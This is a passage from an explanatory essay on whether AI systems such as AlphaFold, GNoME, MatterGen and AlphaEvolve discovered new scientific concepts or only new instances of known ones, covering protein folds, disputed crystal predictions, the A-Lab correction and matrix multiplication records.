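Biologists have made that comparison on a very large scale, looking mainly for new *folds*, and the results are the best case for novelty. *Exploration of novel αβ-protein folds through de novo design* (2023) defines a fold as the arrangement in space of a protein's helices and strands, together with the way the chain connects them. Strands are nearly straight stretches of the chain that can line up side by side into sheets.

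*Clustering predicted structures at the scale of the known protein universe* (Barrio-Hernandez, Yeo et al., 2023) sorted whole proteins by shape. *Uncovering new families and folds in the natural protein universe* (Durairaj, Waterhouse et al., 2023) focused on proteins of unknown function whose predicted structures had very high confidence. *Exploring structural diversity across the protein universe with The Encyclopedia of Domains* (Lau, Bordin et al., 2024) first divided the proteins into domains, the parts that fold independently.

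| Survey | What it sorted | What drew the lines | What looked new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrio-Hernandez and colleagues | 214 million whole proteins | Foldseek, a program that compares shapes | 711,705 of 2.30 million clusters |
| Durairaj and colleagues | 6.1 million groups of similar sequences | Sequence comparison, and a detector of unusual shapes | 290 probable families and at least one fold |
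| Lau and colleagues | Nearly 365 million domains | Three programs that find domains, and a comparison with the CATH catalogue | 7,427 clusters of probable new folds and 6,433 highly symmetric ones |

Foldseek translates a protein's three-dimensional shape into a string of letters, which lets a computer compare shapes almost as fast as text. Barrio-Hernandez and colleagues put two proteins in the same cluster if the match covered 90% of both and had an E-value below 0.01, meaning that they would expect fewer than one such match by chance in a hundred searches. To check the clusters, they ran the method on ECOD, an existing catalogue of protein ancestry. At their threshold, 97.4% of the pairs in a cluster shared an ancestor according to ECOD, compared with 53.3% at an E-value limit of 10. The number of "new" clusters therefore depends on a threshold that people chose and judged against a human-made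 classification.

CATH, the catalogue Lau and colleagues used, dates from the 1990s. It defines a domain slightly differently from SCOP, another catalogue, whose definition depends partly on whether a unit recurs in other proteins. Lau and colleagues concede that there is no exact boundary between a new fold and a very distant variant of an old one, so they ranked their candidates by how unusual they were. Biohub (2026) released an atlas that instead groups proteins by relationships a protein language model learned from sequences.

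### The flower and the toxin

Durairaj and colleagues found their new fold with an alphabet of 1,024 small local shapes. They trained a detector on the shapes that occur in experimental structures and ran it on AlphaFold's predictions. It flagged 699,084 of them as unusual. Many of these were only fragments or long repeats. One was a bacterial protein of 96 amino acids, in which ten short strands form a shallow barrel with long loops on one side. The researchers thought the fold looked like a flower and named it the β-flower.

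A search for similar structures found 43 other groups of proteins, with eight, ten or twelve strands. The twelve-stranded version reminded the researchers of the Tubby domain, which biologists already knew from human and plant proteins. The β-flower has shorter strands than Tubby, and its chain starts at a different point in the barrel, but both have the same pattern of inward-facing, water-repelling amino acids. Pfam, a catalogue of protein families, now lists three β-flower families in the same clan as Tubby.

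The β-flower is a concept by the definition this question started from, though a narrow one. It groups proteins that nobody had grouped before, and it lets biologists make predictions about them, for instance that some sit at bacterial membranes. AlphaFold supplied the coordinates, without which nobody would have seen the shape, but the detector flagged it, and people recognised the group, compared it with Tubby and named it. It is also a familiar type of concept, much as a new beetle species is a new category of animal but doesn't change the idea of a species.

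The same survey produced a discovery about function, which the researchers confirmed in the laboratory. They noticed a group of 1,222 bacterial proteins, most of which databases listed only as having a "domain of unknown function". The genes for these proteins often sat next to a partner gene, and one of the partners was a distant relative of a known antitoxin. Bacteria often keep the genes for a toxin and its antitoxin side by side. A version of AlphaFold predicted that the two proteins would bind to each other, which fitted the idea that they were such a pair. Durairaj and colleagues then put toxins from six species into *E. coli*. The bacteria stopped growing, and they recovered when the researchers added the matching antitoxins. Further tests on one of the toxins showed that it reduced protein production.

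They named the pair TumE and TumA, after the Estonian word for "dark". This finding is a stronger result than the β-flower because it explains what a group of proteins does. The explanation combined evidence from neighbouring genes, predicted structures and experiments, and it used the established concept of a toxin–antitoxin system.

Durairaj and colleagues found their 290 probable families through the mistakes of another AI system, ProtNLM, a language model that had been assigning names to uncharacterised proteins. Where it gave a group of related proteins wildly different names, such as "integrase" and "dynein light chain", they took this as a sign that the names were unreliable because the family was new. The model could not propose a new category, so it spread the proteins across existing ones, and people inferred from the inconsistent names that a category was missing.

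### How much of the protein universe the old categories cover

Most of what AlphaFold predicted fits the categories biologists already had. Lau and colleagues matched nearly 80% of the domains they classified to CATH. Barrio-Hernandez and colleagues found 711,705 unmatched clusters, which made up 31% of the clusters in their survey but contained only 4% of the proteins. Even the more striking new shapes often extend a known pattern. For example, Lau and colleagues found a "propeller" with 11 blades and a class of long symmetrical structures they named "extruded repeats".

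These figures are hard to interpret because AlphaFold learned from known structures and may be less reliable on shapes that differ from them. Barrio-Hernandez and colleagues left out about 13 million structures that matched nothing else, and AlphaFold's average confidence in these was only 59. Some could be new folds that it predicted badly. Confident predictions can also be wrong. Among unannotated structures with confidence above 90 that seemed to have a binding pocket, the researchers found that about a third of the pockets took up so much of the protein that several of the structures were probably wrong.

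People have also found new folds without a neural network. *Exploration of novel αβ-protein folds* reports that researchers wrote rules for how strands can connect in a sheet and used them to predict eight four-stranded folds that nobody had seen in nature. They designed a protein for each, and all eight folded into structures close to the design. For sheets of five to eight strands, the same rules predict more than 10,000 further folds. So once biologists had the concept of a fold, finding new ones was largely exploration in Boden's sense, whether they used rules or a neural network.

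AlphaFold's predictions have also helped explain biology by connecting proteins whose sequences no longer look alike. Barrio-Hernandez and colleagues found that part of AIM2, a human immune protein that detects foreign DNA, is similar in structure to proteins in gut bacteria, although a sequence search from the human gene found no bacterial match. They suggest that the human immune system may have reused an ancient DNA sensor. If they are right, AlphaFold's predictions led to a new explanation, but people proposed it using existing concepts from evolutionary biology.

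### Predicting a structure and explaining how it forms

Jumper and colleagues call structure prediction one component of the protein folding problem. Another is how a chain reaches its folded shape. If each of 100 amino acids could take three positions, the chain would have 3<sup>100</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>, possible shapes. It could never pass through them all, yet many proteins fold in less than a second. An explanation of folding would describe the steps the chain goes through and the forces behind them.

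AlphaFold's calculation also has steps. Jumper and colleagues read out a structure after every Evoformer block in each of four passes through the network, which gave 192 intermediate structures per protein. For some proteins, the final shape appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, the network kept rearranging the pieces through nearly its full depth. The final module frequently breaks the chain while it moves the pieces, which a real protein cannot do, so the sequence of structures is not a record of how the protein folds.

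*Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (Outeiral, Nissley and Deane, 2022) compared the intermediate shapes from several prediction programs with laboratory data on folding. The programs captured a little information about how proteins fold, but a trivial rule based on features such as chain length did better. A program can evidently be very good at predicting a protein's final shape while providing little information about how the protein folds into it.

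### Did the network learn physics?

A network could learn why a protein's folded shape is stable without learning how the protein folds. Physicists describe a protein's possible shapes as a landscape in which height represents energy, and most proteins settle at the lowest point. James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov argued in 2022 that AlphaFold has learned an accurate version of this landscape. In their account, which *Protein Language Models and Structure Prediction* (2022) summarises, information from the protein's evolutionary relatives helps the network find the right valley, and the learned energy function identifies the bottom. Their evidence was that AlphaFold could rank candidate structures of a protein by quality even without information from relatives.

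Earlier results from Jumper and colleagues fit this account. AlphaFold's accuracy drops sharply when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, but going beyond 100 adds little. They suspected that the network needs the related sequences to find roughly the right structure but relies on them much less to refine it.

Proteins that switch between two folds are a good test, because a correct energy landscape should have two valleys for them. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, combined more than 280,000 structures from several ways of running AlphaFold 2 and 3. These included the second fold for only 35% of the switching proteins that were probably in the training data, and the researchers concluded that some of these successes came from memorized training structures. Schafer and Porter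 (2024), in *AlphaFold2’s training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, tested this with a version of the network trained on fewer structures and also traced the successes largely to the training set. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, a review from January 2026, concludes that newer systems readily predict a protein's dominant shape but often struggle with the alternative.

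The loss rewards a single structure, so a network might represent the second energy valley but never output the corresponding fold. But another review, *Fold-switching proteins* (2025), notes that the systems miss the second fold even when the alignment clearly contains the evolutionary signal for it. On Roney and Ovchinnikov's account, that signal should have led the network to the right valley. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (2024) proposes instead that AlphaFold relies on sophisticated pattern recognition.

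Masters and colleagues tested the physics more directly by altering binding pockets. They started with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. AlphaFold 3 placed the ATP within 0.2 ångströms of its true position. They then changed the 11 amino acids that touch the ATP to glycine, the smallest amino acid. This change removes nearly everything that holds the ATP in place, but AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems still put it in the pocket. When they filled the pocket with bulky phenylalanine instead, two of the systems left the ATP entirely inside, and several predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

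CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on a complex that was not, and three of the systems gave similar results. They then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. Among predictions with a confidence above 80, it placed the molecule correctly in 78% of the unaltered complexes. In the altered complexes, it still put the molecule in its original place 42% to 52% of the time, depending on the type of change.

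The test is a little harsh, because these systems have to put the molecule somewhere, and Masters and colleagues inferred from physical principles, not laboratory measurements, that the altered pockets would not hold it. A glycine pocket might still bind ATP weakly. Even so, the overlapping atoms are errors. But AlphaFold 3 did respond to changes in the small molecule itself. As the researchers added methyl groups to a sugar, making it bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds, the system gradually moved it out of its pocket. Most likely, these networks have learned some regularities that agree with physics, but familiar patterns often override them.

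AlphaFold would not have given biology a new category even on the most favourable reading of how it works. If Roney and Ovchinnikov are right, it has learned to estimate a protein's energy very well, but biophysicists were already using that energy to explain stable folds in the 1970s. Their critics think the network relies on resemblance to structures it has seen, in which case any new concept would have to be hidden in the patterns it uses to recognise them.

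## Did GNoME discover new kinds of material or more members of known kinds?

AlphaFold mostly predicts the shapes of proteins that already exist. GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration), which Google DeepMind published in 2023, proposes crystals that may never have existed, so it had a better chance of finding a new kind of thing. The company's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), reported 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 stable materials. Chemists have since disputed both whether the crystals are new and whether they should be called materials.

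### How GNoME proposes and tests crystals

A crystal is a pattern of atoms that repeats in three dimensions. Describing one requires only the shape of the repeating block, called the unit cell, and the element at each position inside it. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) explains that GNoME starts from known crystals in public databases and generates candidates in two ways.

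GNoME generates candidate materials in two ways. The first is to swap elements. Common substitution methods replace every atom of an element at once, but GNoME can also replace only some of them. For example, replacing half of the B atoms in a perovskite with the formula A<sub>2</sub>B<sub>2</sub>O<sub>6</sub> with another element, B′, gives a "double perovskite", A<sub>2</sub>BB′O<sub>6</sub>, which a full replacement cannot produce. Full and partial swaps together produced more than a billion candidates. The second way starts from a chemical formula alone. If the formula looks promising, a program places the atoms at random 100 times, within some symmetry rules, and adjusts each arrangement until it reaches a nearby low-energy state.

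A neural network then estimates each candidate's energy. It treats atoms as points, links those that are less than 4 ångströms apart, and passes information along the links. The best candidates go to the verifier, density functional theory (DFT), a standard method for approximating a material's energy from quantum mechanics. The DFT results become new training data, and the stable crystals become starting points for more swaps. Merchant and colleagues ran six rounds of this. The share of proposed structures that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80%. For proposed formulas, the share rose from under 3% to 33%, compared with 1% in earlier work. The network also made accurate predictions for crystals with five or more elements, which its training data did not include.

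### What "stable" means

In GNoME, a crystal counts as stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by forming other known crystals. Chemists check this with a convex hull diagram, which plots energy per atom against composition.

Suppose pure A and pure B both have an energy of 0, and the compound AB has an energy of −0.50 electronvolts (eV) per atom. The four atoms in A<sub>3</sub>B could instead form one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A, with a total energy of 2 × (−0.50) = −1.00 eV, or −0.25 eV per atom. On a plot of energy per atom against composition, the straight line from A to AB has this same value at A<sub>3</sub>B. The hull consists of such lines between the lowest points. A candidate for A<sub>3</sub>B at −0.20 eV per atom is 0.05 eV per atom above the hull, so it could lower its energy by separating into A and AB. A candidate at −0.27 eV per atom is below the line, so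 it becomes a new corner of the hull.

Each new corner lowers the hull around it, so nearby compositions need a lower energy to count as stable. Suppose the same search finds an A<sub>2</sub>B at −0.34. The old line passes that composition at −0.333, so A<sub>2</sub>B is stable compared with the old database. But the new A<sub>3</sub>B has lowered the line to −0.347, which leaves A<sub>2</sub>B slightly above the updated hull. GNoME therefore has two headline counts. About 2.2 million structures were stable compared with earlier databases, but only 381,000 were still on the hull after they were also compared with one another. Adding the new structures also left at least 5,000 older "stable" crystals above the hull.

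People fixed this criterion before the search began. It assumes a temperature of absolute zero and a particular approximation in DFT. When Merchant and colleagues repeated the calculation with a more accurate approximation, 84% of the new two- and three-element crystals were still stable. GNoME could move the hull by finding new crystals, but it could not change which property it searched for.

### Is a new prototype a new category?

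The best evidence that GNoME found new kinds of crystal is its count of *prototypes*. A prototype is the pattern in which a crystal's atoms are arranged, regardless of which elements they are. Table salt and magnesium oxide, for example, share one. XtalFinder, a program that compares crystal structures, found more than 45,500 new prototypes among GNoME's stable crystals. The Materials Project, one of the databases GNoME started from, had about 8,000.

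A prototype can be a real concept. "Perovskite" groups a great many compounds, and chemists use it to predict what will happen when they change an ingredient. But a program can produce a new prototype almost automatically. If it replaces half of the B atoms in a perovskite with another element, B′, one type of position becomes two, so the pattern is different even though every atom is roughly where it was. Merchant and colleagues traced 232,477 of the 381,000 stable crystals to a partial replacement of this sort. Whether such a pattern is a useful category depends on whether B and B′ occupy separate positions. If they are mixed at random over the same positions, the crystal is an ordinary perovskite.

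In 1982, Dan Shechtman found an alloy whose atoms formed an ordered pattern that never repeated. Such "quasicrystals" eventually led crystallographers to change their definition of a crystal. GNoME could not have proposed one, because it can only represent candidates as repeating unit cells.

### Cheetham and Seshadri's objections

A few months after GNoME's release, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined its output in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*. They argue that an important prediction should be novel, credible and useful, and they found little evidence of compounds that were all three.

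To test novelty, they picked ten of the 384,870 entries in the published database at random, and for every one they found a known crystal with essentially the same structure. One entry was Hf<sub>4</sub>Ir<sub>8</sub>N<sub>4</sub>NbZr<sub>11</sub>. Hafnium and zirconium are so alike that they would almost certainly share positions in a real crystal, and niobium would probably join them. Counted together, these three metals make up 16 atoms, to 8 of iridium and 4 of nitrogen. That 4:2:1 ratio gives the known compound Zr<sub>4</sub>Ir<sub>2</sub>N, with hafnium and niobium replacing some of the zirconium.

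Cheetham and Seshadri doubt that some GNoME entries are credible, such as TbSmF<sub>30</sub>, which contains whole fluorine molecules and would be very unlikely to exist at normal pressure. They also question the usefulness of the more than 18,000 entries that contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute quantities. Finally, they argue that a compound becomes a material only when it does something useful, so GNoME produced a list of proposed compounds and no new materials. This last objection is mostly about the definition of "material".

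Ten entries is a small sample. Even if a quarter of the database's entries had new structure types, ten random picks would miss them all about 6% of the time. Cheetham and Seshadri expect that GNoME has found some new structure types, but not many, because of an old rule of Linus Pauling's that most crystals consist of a few recurring units such as tetrahedra and octahedra. They also consider the underlying approach sound.

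Cheetham and Seshadri's statistics on symmetry are stronger evidence because they cover the whole database. GNoME's four most common symmetry types, which make up about a third of its entries, have no centre of symmetry, meaning no point through which every atom has an identical partner on the opposite side. Among experimentally recorded crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks such a centre, and it accounts for about 1% of structures. They attribute the difference mainly to GNoME giving similar elements separate positions where real crystals would mix them.

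### Mixed crystals that look like new ones

Sodium chloride and potassium chloride can form a single crystal in which sodium and potassium atoms are scattered at random over the same positions. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain *disorder*. A crystallographer can describe each of these positions as 60% sodium and 40% potassium, for example. DFT cannot calculate with 60% of an atom, so GNoME and the databases built for DFT put one element at each position. Each ordered arrangement of sodium and potassium then looks like a different compound.

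Calculations at absolute zero hide the mistake because entropy favours mixing only above that temperature. At 1,000 kelvin, the entropy of a random half-and-half mixture lowers its free energy (energy minus temperature times entropy) by about 0.06 eV for every atom on a mixed position. Keeping two elements as similar as terbium and samarium on separate positions saves little energy, so they will almost certainly mix. Chemists already had a category for mixed crystals, but GNoME could not represent them, so it counted ordered versions of them as discoveries.

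Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, found disorder in 47% of roughly 220,000 entries in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main record of crystals from experiments. They trained a network to predict from a chemical formula whether a crystal will be disordered, and it was right 90% of the time on test data. The team also ran its tool on databases of predicted materials, and more than 80% of the entries in one database were probably disordered, according to the University of Bayreuth's *New Study Reveals Limitations of AI-Based Material Prediction* (2025). *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) examined 55,619 four-element crystals from GNoME that its model classified as possible to make. About 70% had at least three metals, two of them close enough in size that they might mix. That figure probably overstates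 the problem, since Jakob and colleagues found that similar elements do not always mix.

*Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that tests whether a predicted crystal starts a new family or joins a known one. An ordered crystal has less symmetry than the disordered (mixed) crystal it derives from, and the mathematics of symmetry limits what that "parent" can be. The program generates the possible parents and looks them up in the ICSD. In a sample of 50,000 stable GNoME crystals, only 0.73% had a known disordered parent.

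Yamazaki and colleagues treat this figure as a lower bound, so it supports GNoME less than it appears to. Their program finds a parent only if someone has already recorded a disordered crystal of the same elements, and GNoME mostly explored combinations that few people have tried. Cheetham and Seshadri also accepted matches between different elements, such as actinium for lanthanum, so the two results are compatible. Most of GNoME's entries are new combinations of elements, and a large share of them probably have familiar structures.

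### The A-Lab dispute

On the day the GNoME paper appeared, a team at Berkeley described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that mixes powders, heats them and identifies the products with X-rays. They took their targets from the Materials Project and cross-checked them against DeepMind's data. The team originally reported that the robots had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days.

Leeman and colleagues examined the products and concluded that none was new. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered crystals. They thought the software had misread many of the X-ray patterns, often by overlooking a mixture of known compounds that fitted better. They argue that researchers must show that a new compound fits the pattern and also rule out the known compounds that might have formed, because different structures can produce almost the same pattern.

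The Berkeley team replied in January 2026 with an *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026), explaining that they had meant the materials were new to the platform, "not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and stand by 36 of the 40 successes, but found the other four inconclusive. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), now reports success on 36 of 57 targets and counts a synthesis as successful if it yields an ordered or partly disordered version of the target.

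By that standard, the A-Lab can make compounds for which it had no recipe, which is an achievement in automation. But the correction withdraws the claim of scientific novelty, and later work supports the critics. Yamazaki and colleagues count 22 known disordered parents for 35 compounds that the A-Lab reported making, including three parents that Leeman and colleagues had suspected but not identified. The experiment also shows the limits of the hull as a guide to synthesis. All the targets were on the hull or very close to it, and within that narrow range the calculated energy showed no clear relation to which ones the robots made.

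### What people have made and used

GNoME worked from databases as they stood in 2021. By the time of publication, experimenters had independently made 736 crystals that matched its predictions. Many of the predictions are therefore credible, but the experimenters did not need GNoME to find those crystals.

People have to do a lot of selecting to get from a list of predicted materials to a physical sample. Helix (2026) describes a project in which researchers started with AI predictions, removed compounds containing rare or toxic elements and chose six to try to make. They reported one new crystal, made of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen.

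GNoME's calculations may prove more useful than its list of predicted crystals. Merchant and colleagues used the calculations to train a second network that predicts the forces between atoms and can be used to simulate how ions move through a solid. It was accurate for melted materials and for crystals with missing atoms, although it had trained on neither. The network adds new predictive power, but it predicts quantities that physicists already used.

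### MatterGen and later generators

Unlike GNoME, Microsoft's MatterGen proposes crystals by diffusion, as AlphaFold 3 does with protein structures, and can target a chosen chemistry, symmetry or magnetic property. In *MatterGen*, Zeni, Pinsler and Zügner (2023) report that its structures are more than twice as likely to be new and stable as those of earlier generators. But the model still represents a crystal as a unit cell with atoms at coordinates inside it.

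People can also change MatterGen's target. *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) describes a search for ferroelectric materials, which have an electrical polarisation that a voltage can reverse. In hafnium oxide, the ferroelectric form typically lies about 0.05 eV per atom above the most stable one, so a search that kept only crystals on the hull would miss it. The researchers therefore asked for structures about 0.1 eV above the hull. They, not MatterGen, made this change, based on their knowledge of what the material was for.

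MatterGen's best-known product had the same problem as the A-Lab's. In 2025, the Microsoft team published the full results and described a laboratory sample of TaCr<sub>2</sub>O<sub>6</sub>, a crystal the system had proposed. Tantalum and chromium were mixed in the sample. Juelsholt (2026) argues in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the sample is essentially a compound first reported in 1971, and that MatterGen's training data contained three ordered versions of that compound. Nobody had reported the exact proportions MatterGen proposed, but Juelsholt replies that one can name endless new proportions within a known mixed series, and that a new one matters only if it opens an unexplored region or improves a property. This one did neither, and it was slightly easier to compress than the 1971 compound, with a bulk modulus of 169 gigapascals against 181.

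Other systems change the representation. WyFormer describes a crystal by its symmetry and by which groups of equivalent positions each element fills. When Yamazaki and colleagues trained WyFormer and MatterGen on the same large dataset, 0.96% of WyFormer's crystals had a known disordered parent, compared with 3.67% of MatterGen's. But DiffCSP++, another symmetry-based generator, did slightly worse than FlowMM, which places atoms freely, so using symmetry does not always help.

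Petersen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Dis-GEN*, describe a system that can generate disordered crystals, in which a group of equivalent positions can hold fractions of several elements or be partly empty. They trained it on 138,692 experimental structures, more than half of them disordered. In tests on crystals outside the training data, it reproduced these fractions with an average error of 0.06. Dis-GEN can therefore represent crystals that GNoME and MatterGen cannot, which makes its search space larger. But people made that change, using a notation that crystallographers already had. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials*, a review from May 2026, says such generators still need a way to tell new disordered materials from ordered versions of known ones.

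People would still choose the objective even if disorder could be described completely. MIT News (2025) reports that generators from Google, Microsoft and Meta perform poorly at designing materials with exotic quantum properties. One example is the quantum spin liquid, a material whose atomic magnets do not settle into a fixed pattern even near absolute zero. A decade of research has identified only about a dozen candidates. Physicists defined this class by its magnetic behaviour, and a low position on the convex hull does not indicate whether a crystal belongs to it.

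## Does AlphaEvolve discover ideas or only better constructions?

GNoME can only return repeating crystals, but Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, writes computer programs, which can define almost anything. If AI systems fail to form new concepts because humans choose their representations, AlphaEvolve is a good candidate for an exception. It has found constructions that mathematicians had missed, but it is harder to decide whether any of them contains a new idea.

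### How the loop works

The user describes the problem in ordinary language, supplies a starting program (which can be naive) and writes a second program that scores candidates. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the cycle that AlphaEvolve then repeats. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from an archive and puts them into a prompt. A language model proposes changes to the code, and the scoring program runs the changed version. The better programs go into the archive, and later prompts draw on them.

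If AlphaEvolve's archive kept only the highest scorers, near-copies of one program would soon fill it. The designers therefore decided in advance that the system would evolve several populations separately and keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

The loop comes from FunSearch, a 2023 DeepMind system that found new cap sets, which are sets of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small language model. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, can optimize for several scores at once, and needs only thousands of samples. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), the computer scientist Ernest Davis, otherwise a critic, calls this drop in samples remarkable and grants that AlphaEvolve works on a much wider range of problems.

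For most mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for the answer rather than one that contains it. The program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, so one slow call to the language model can set off millions of quick attempts. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* calls this "search mode" and notes the drawback that people cannot easily interpret the resulting programs.

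### From 49 multiplications to 48

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications, two for each of the four entries in the answer. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write Strassen's products like this:

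$$\begin{aligned}
p_1&=a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) & p_2&=(a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}\\
p_3&=(a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11} & p_4&=(a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22})\\
p_5&=(a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}) & p_6&=a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11})\\
p_7&=(a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12})
\end{aligned}$$

The top right entry of the answer should be a<sub>11</sub>b<sub>12</sub> + a<sub>12</sub>b<sub>22</sub>. Adding p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> gives that, because the two a<sub>11</sub>b<sub>22</sub> terms cancel. The bottom left entry is p<sub>3</sub> + p<sub>6</sub>, the top left is p<sub>4</sub> + p<sub>5</sub> + p<sub>6</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>, and the bottom right is p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>5</sub> + p<sub>7</sub> − p<sub>3</sub>.

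The entries can themselves be matrices. A 4 × 4 matrix can be cut into four 2 × 2 blocks, and Strassen's method then needs seven products of blocks, each of which takes seven multiplications, for a total of 49 instead of the usual 64. This works because Strassen's formulas never swap the order of two factors, which would change the result when the factors are matrices. AlphaEvolve found a scheme that also keeps the factors in order and multiplies 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers (numbers that can include the square root of −1) with 48 multiplications.

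Saving one multiplication matters more for larger matrices. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix can be split into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, and each block split again, through five levels. The number of multiplications then falls by almost 10%, from 49<sup>5</sup> (about 282 million) to 48<sup>5</sup> (about 255 million).

Such a scheme specifies how much each of the 16 entries of each matrix contributes to each product, and how much each product contributes to each of the 16 entries of the answer. That takes 48 numbers per product, or 2,304 for all 48 products. These numbers must satisfy 4,096 equations, which together guarantee that the answer is right for every pair of matrices. Mathematicians describe this as splitting a *tensor*, here a three-dimensional table of numbers, into simple pieces, one for each multiplication. AlphaEvolve therefore searched for a kind of object that mathematicians had defined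 decades earlier.

AlphaEvolve changed the program that searches for the 2,304 numbers, rather than adjusting the numbers itself. People gave it a skeleton of that program, which uses gradient descent, a standard method of small step-by-step improvements. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system then made 15 successive changes, which affected the optimiser, the starting values and the loss function. AlphaEvolve therefore rewrote the objective that guided the inner search, but people still set the outer goal of finding a correct scheme with as few multiplications as possible.

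*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve tried 54 matrix sizes, matching the best known count in 38 and improving it in 14. It fell short in the other two.

### Who found 48 first

In March 2024, Igor Kaporin submitted a paper to a Russian journal reporting a 4 × 4 scheme with 48 multiplications. This was more than a year before DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme as the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting. In *Finding complex-valued solutions of Brent equations using nonlinear least squares*, Kaporin (2024) assumed that the scheme would have certain symmetries, which reduced the number of unknowns and equations several-fold, and then solved the equations numerically without using a language model.

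The two schemes differ, however, in whether they need complex numbers. Changing the coordinates in which a scheme describes the matrices often gives an equivalent scheme, and this can add or remove complex numbers without changing the number of multiplications. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026) proved in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* that no such change can remove the complex numbers from Kaporin's scheme. But Dumas and colleagues found a change of coordinates that leaves only fractions in AlphaEvolve's scheme, so it now works in any number system where one can divide by 2.

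Their version also resolves an objection from Davis. It uses fractions instead of complex numbers, so it needs only 48 multiplications for ordinary matrices. The original scheme could have needed as many as 144, far more than Strassen's 49, because multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications.

Others have kept improving the scheme. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) reduced its rounding errors, and *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) cut the number of additions and other minor operations to 204. The scheme's 48 multiplications are still the fewest known, according to the University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*. All this work treats AlphaEvolve's scheme as a construction worth studying, but the concepts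 that people used to understand and improve it, such as the symmetries of the tensor, were already in the literature by the 1970s.

A result from August 2026 makes the division of labour between researchers and AlphaEvolve unusually easy to measure. Theorists want to find the smallest exponent ω such that two very large n × n matrices can be multiplied in roughly n<sup>ω</sup> steps. Every improvement of the past 40 years has relied on the laser method. Its latest form turns the search for a better exponent into an optimisation problem, and the theorists who formulated that problem also proved that any admissible solution gives a valid bound on ω. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) reformulated the problem so that they could solve a larger version, with about 7 million variables instead of 25,000.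 They wrote a new optimiser for it and then used AlphaEvolve to improve that optimiser.

The bound on ω fell from 2.371339 to 2.371177. AlphaEvolve contributed about 40% of that drop, and the human-designed optimiser had already achieved the rest. People also supplied the laser method, the optimisation problem and the theorem that makes its solutions meaningful.

### One more sphere in 11 dimensions

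AlphaEvolve also raised the record for the kissing number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. The proved upper limit is 868, so the true value could still be much higher.

Davis, who stresses that he is not a mathematician, doubts that the extra sphere matters much. Mikhail Ganzhinov set the previous record of 592 through a general study of highly symmetric arrangements, which gave better values in 10, 11 and 14 dimensions. Davis finds that approach more interesting and more likely to lead to further results, because AlphaEvolve's arrangement seems arbitrary by comparison. This is a fair way to separate a construction from an idea, since Ganzhinov's record came with a method that others could apply elsewhere.

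### The 67-problem study

When DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, it had tried the system on just over 50 open problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of them, beat it in about 20%, and fell short in the rest. In November 2025, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner published a larger test on 67 problems, some of them already solved. They report similar results, with AlphaEvolve rediscovering the best known solution in most cases, improving on it in several, and falling short in others. Preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours. They concede that experts using conventional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements.

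AlphaEvolve's results depended heavily on how people wrote the scorer. One problem asks how many cylinders can all touch one another. The obvious score is the number of touching cylinders, but it is the same whether two cylinders almost touch or are far apart, so it doesn't show when the search is getting closer. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better and faster.

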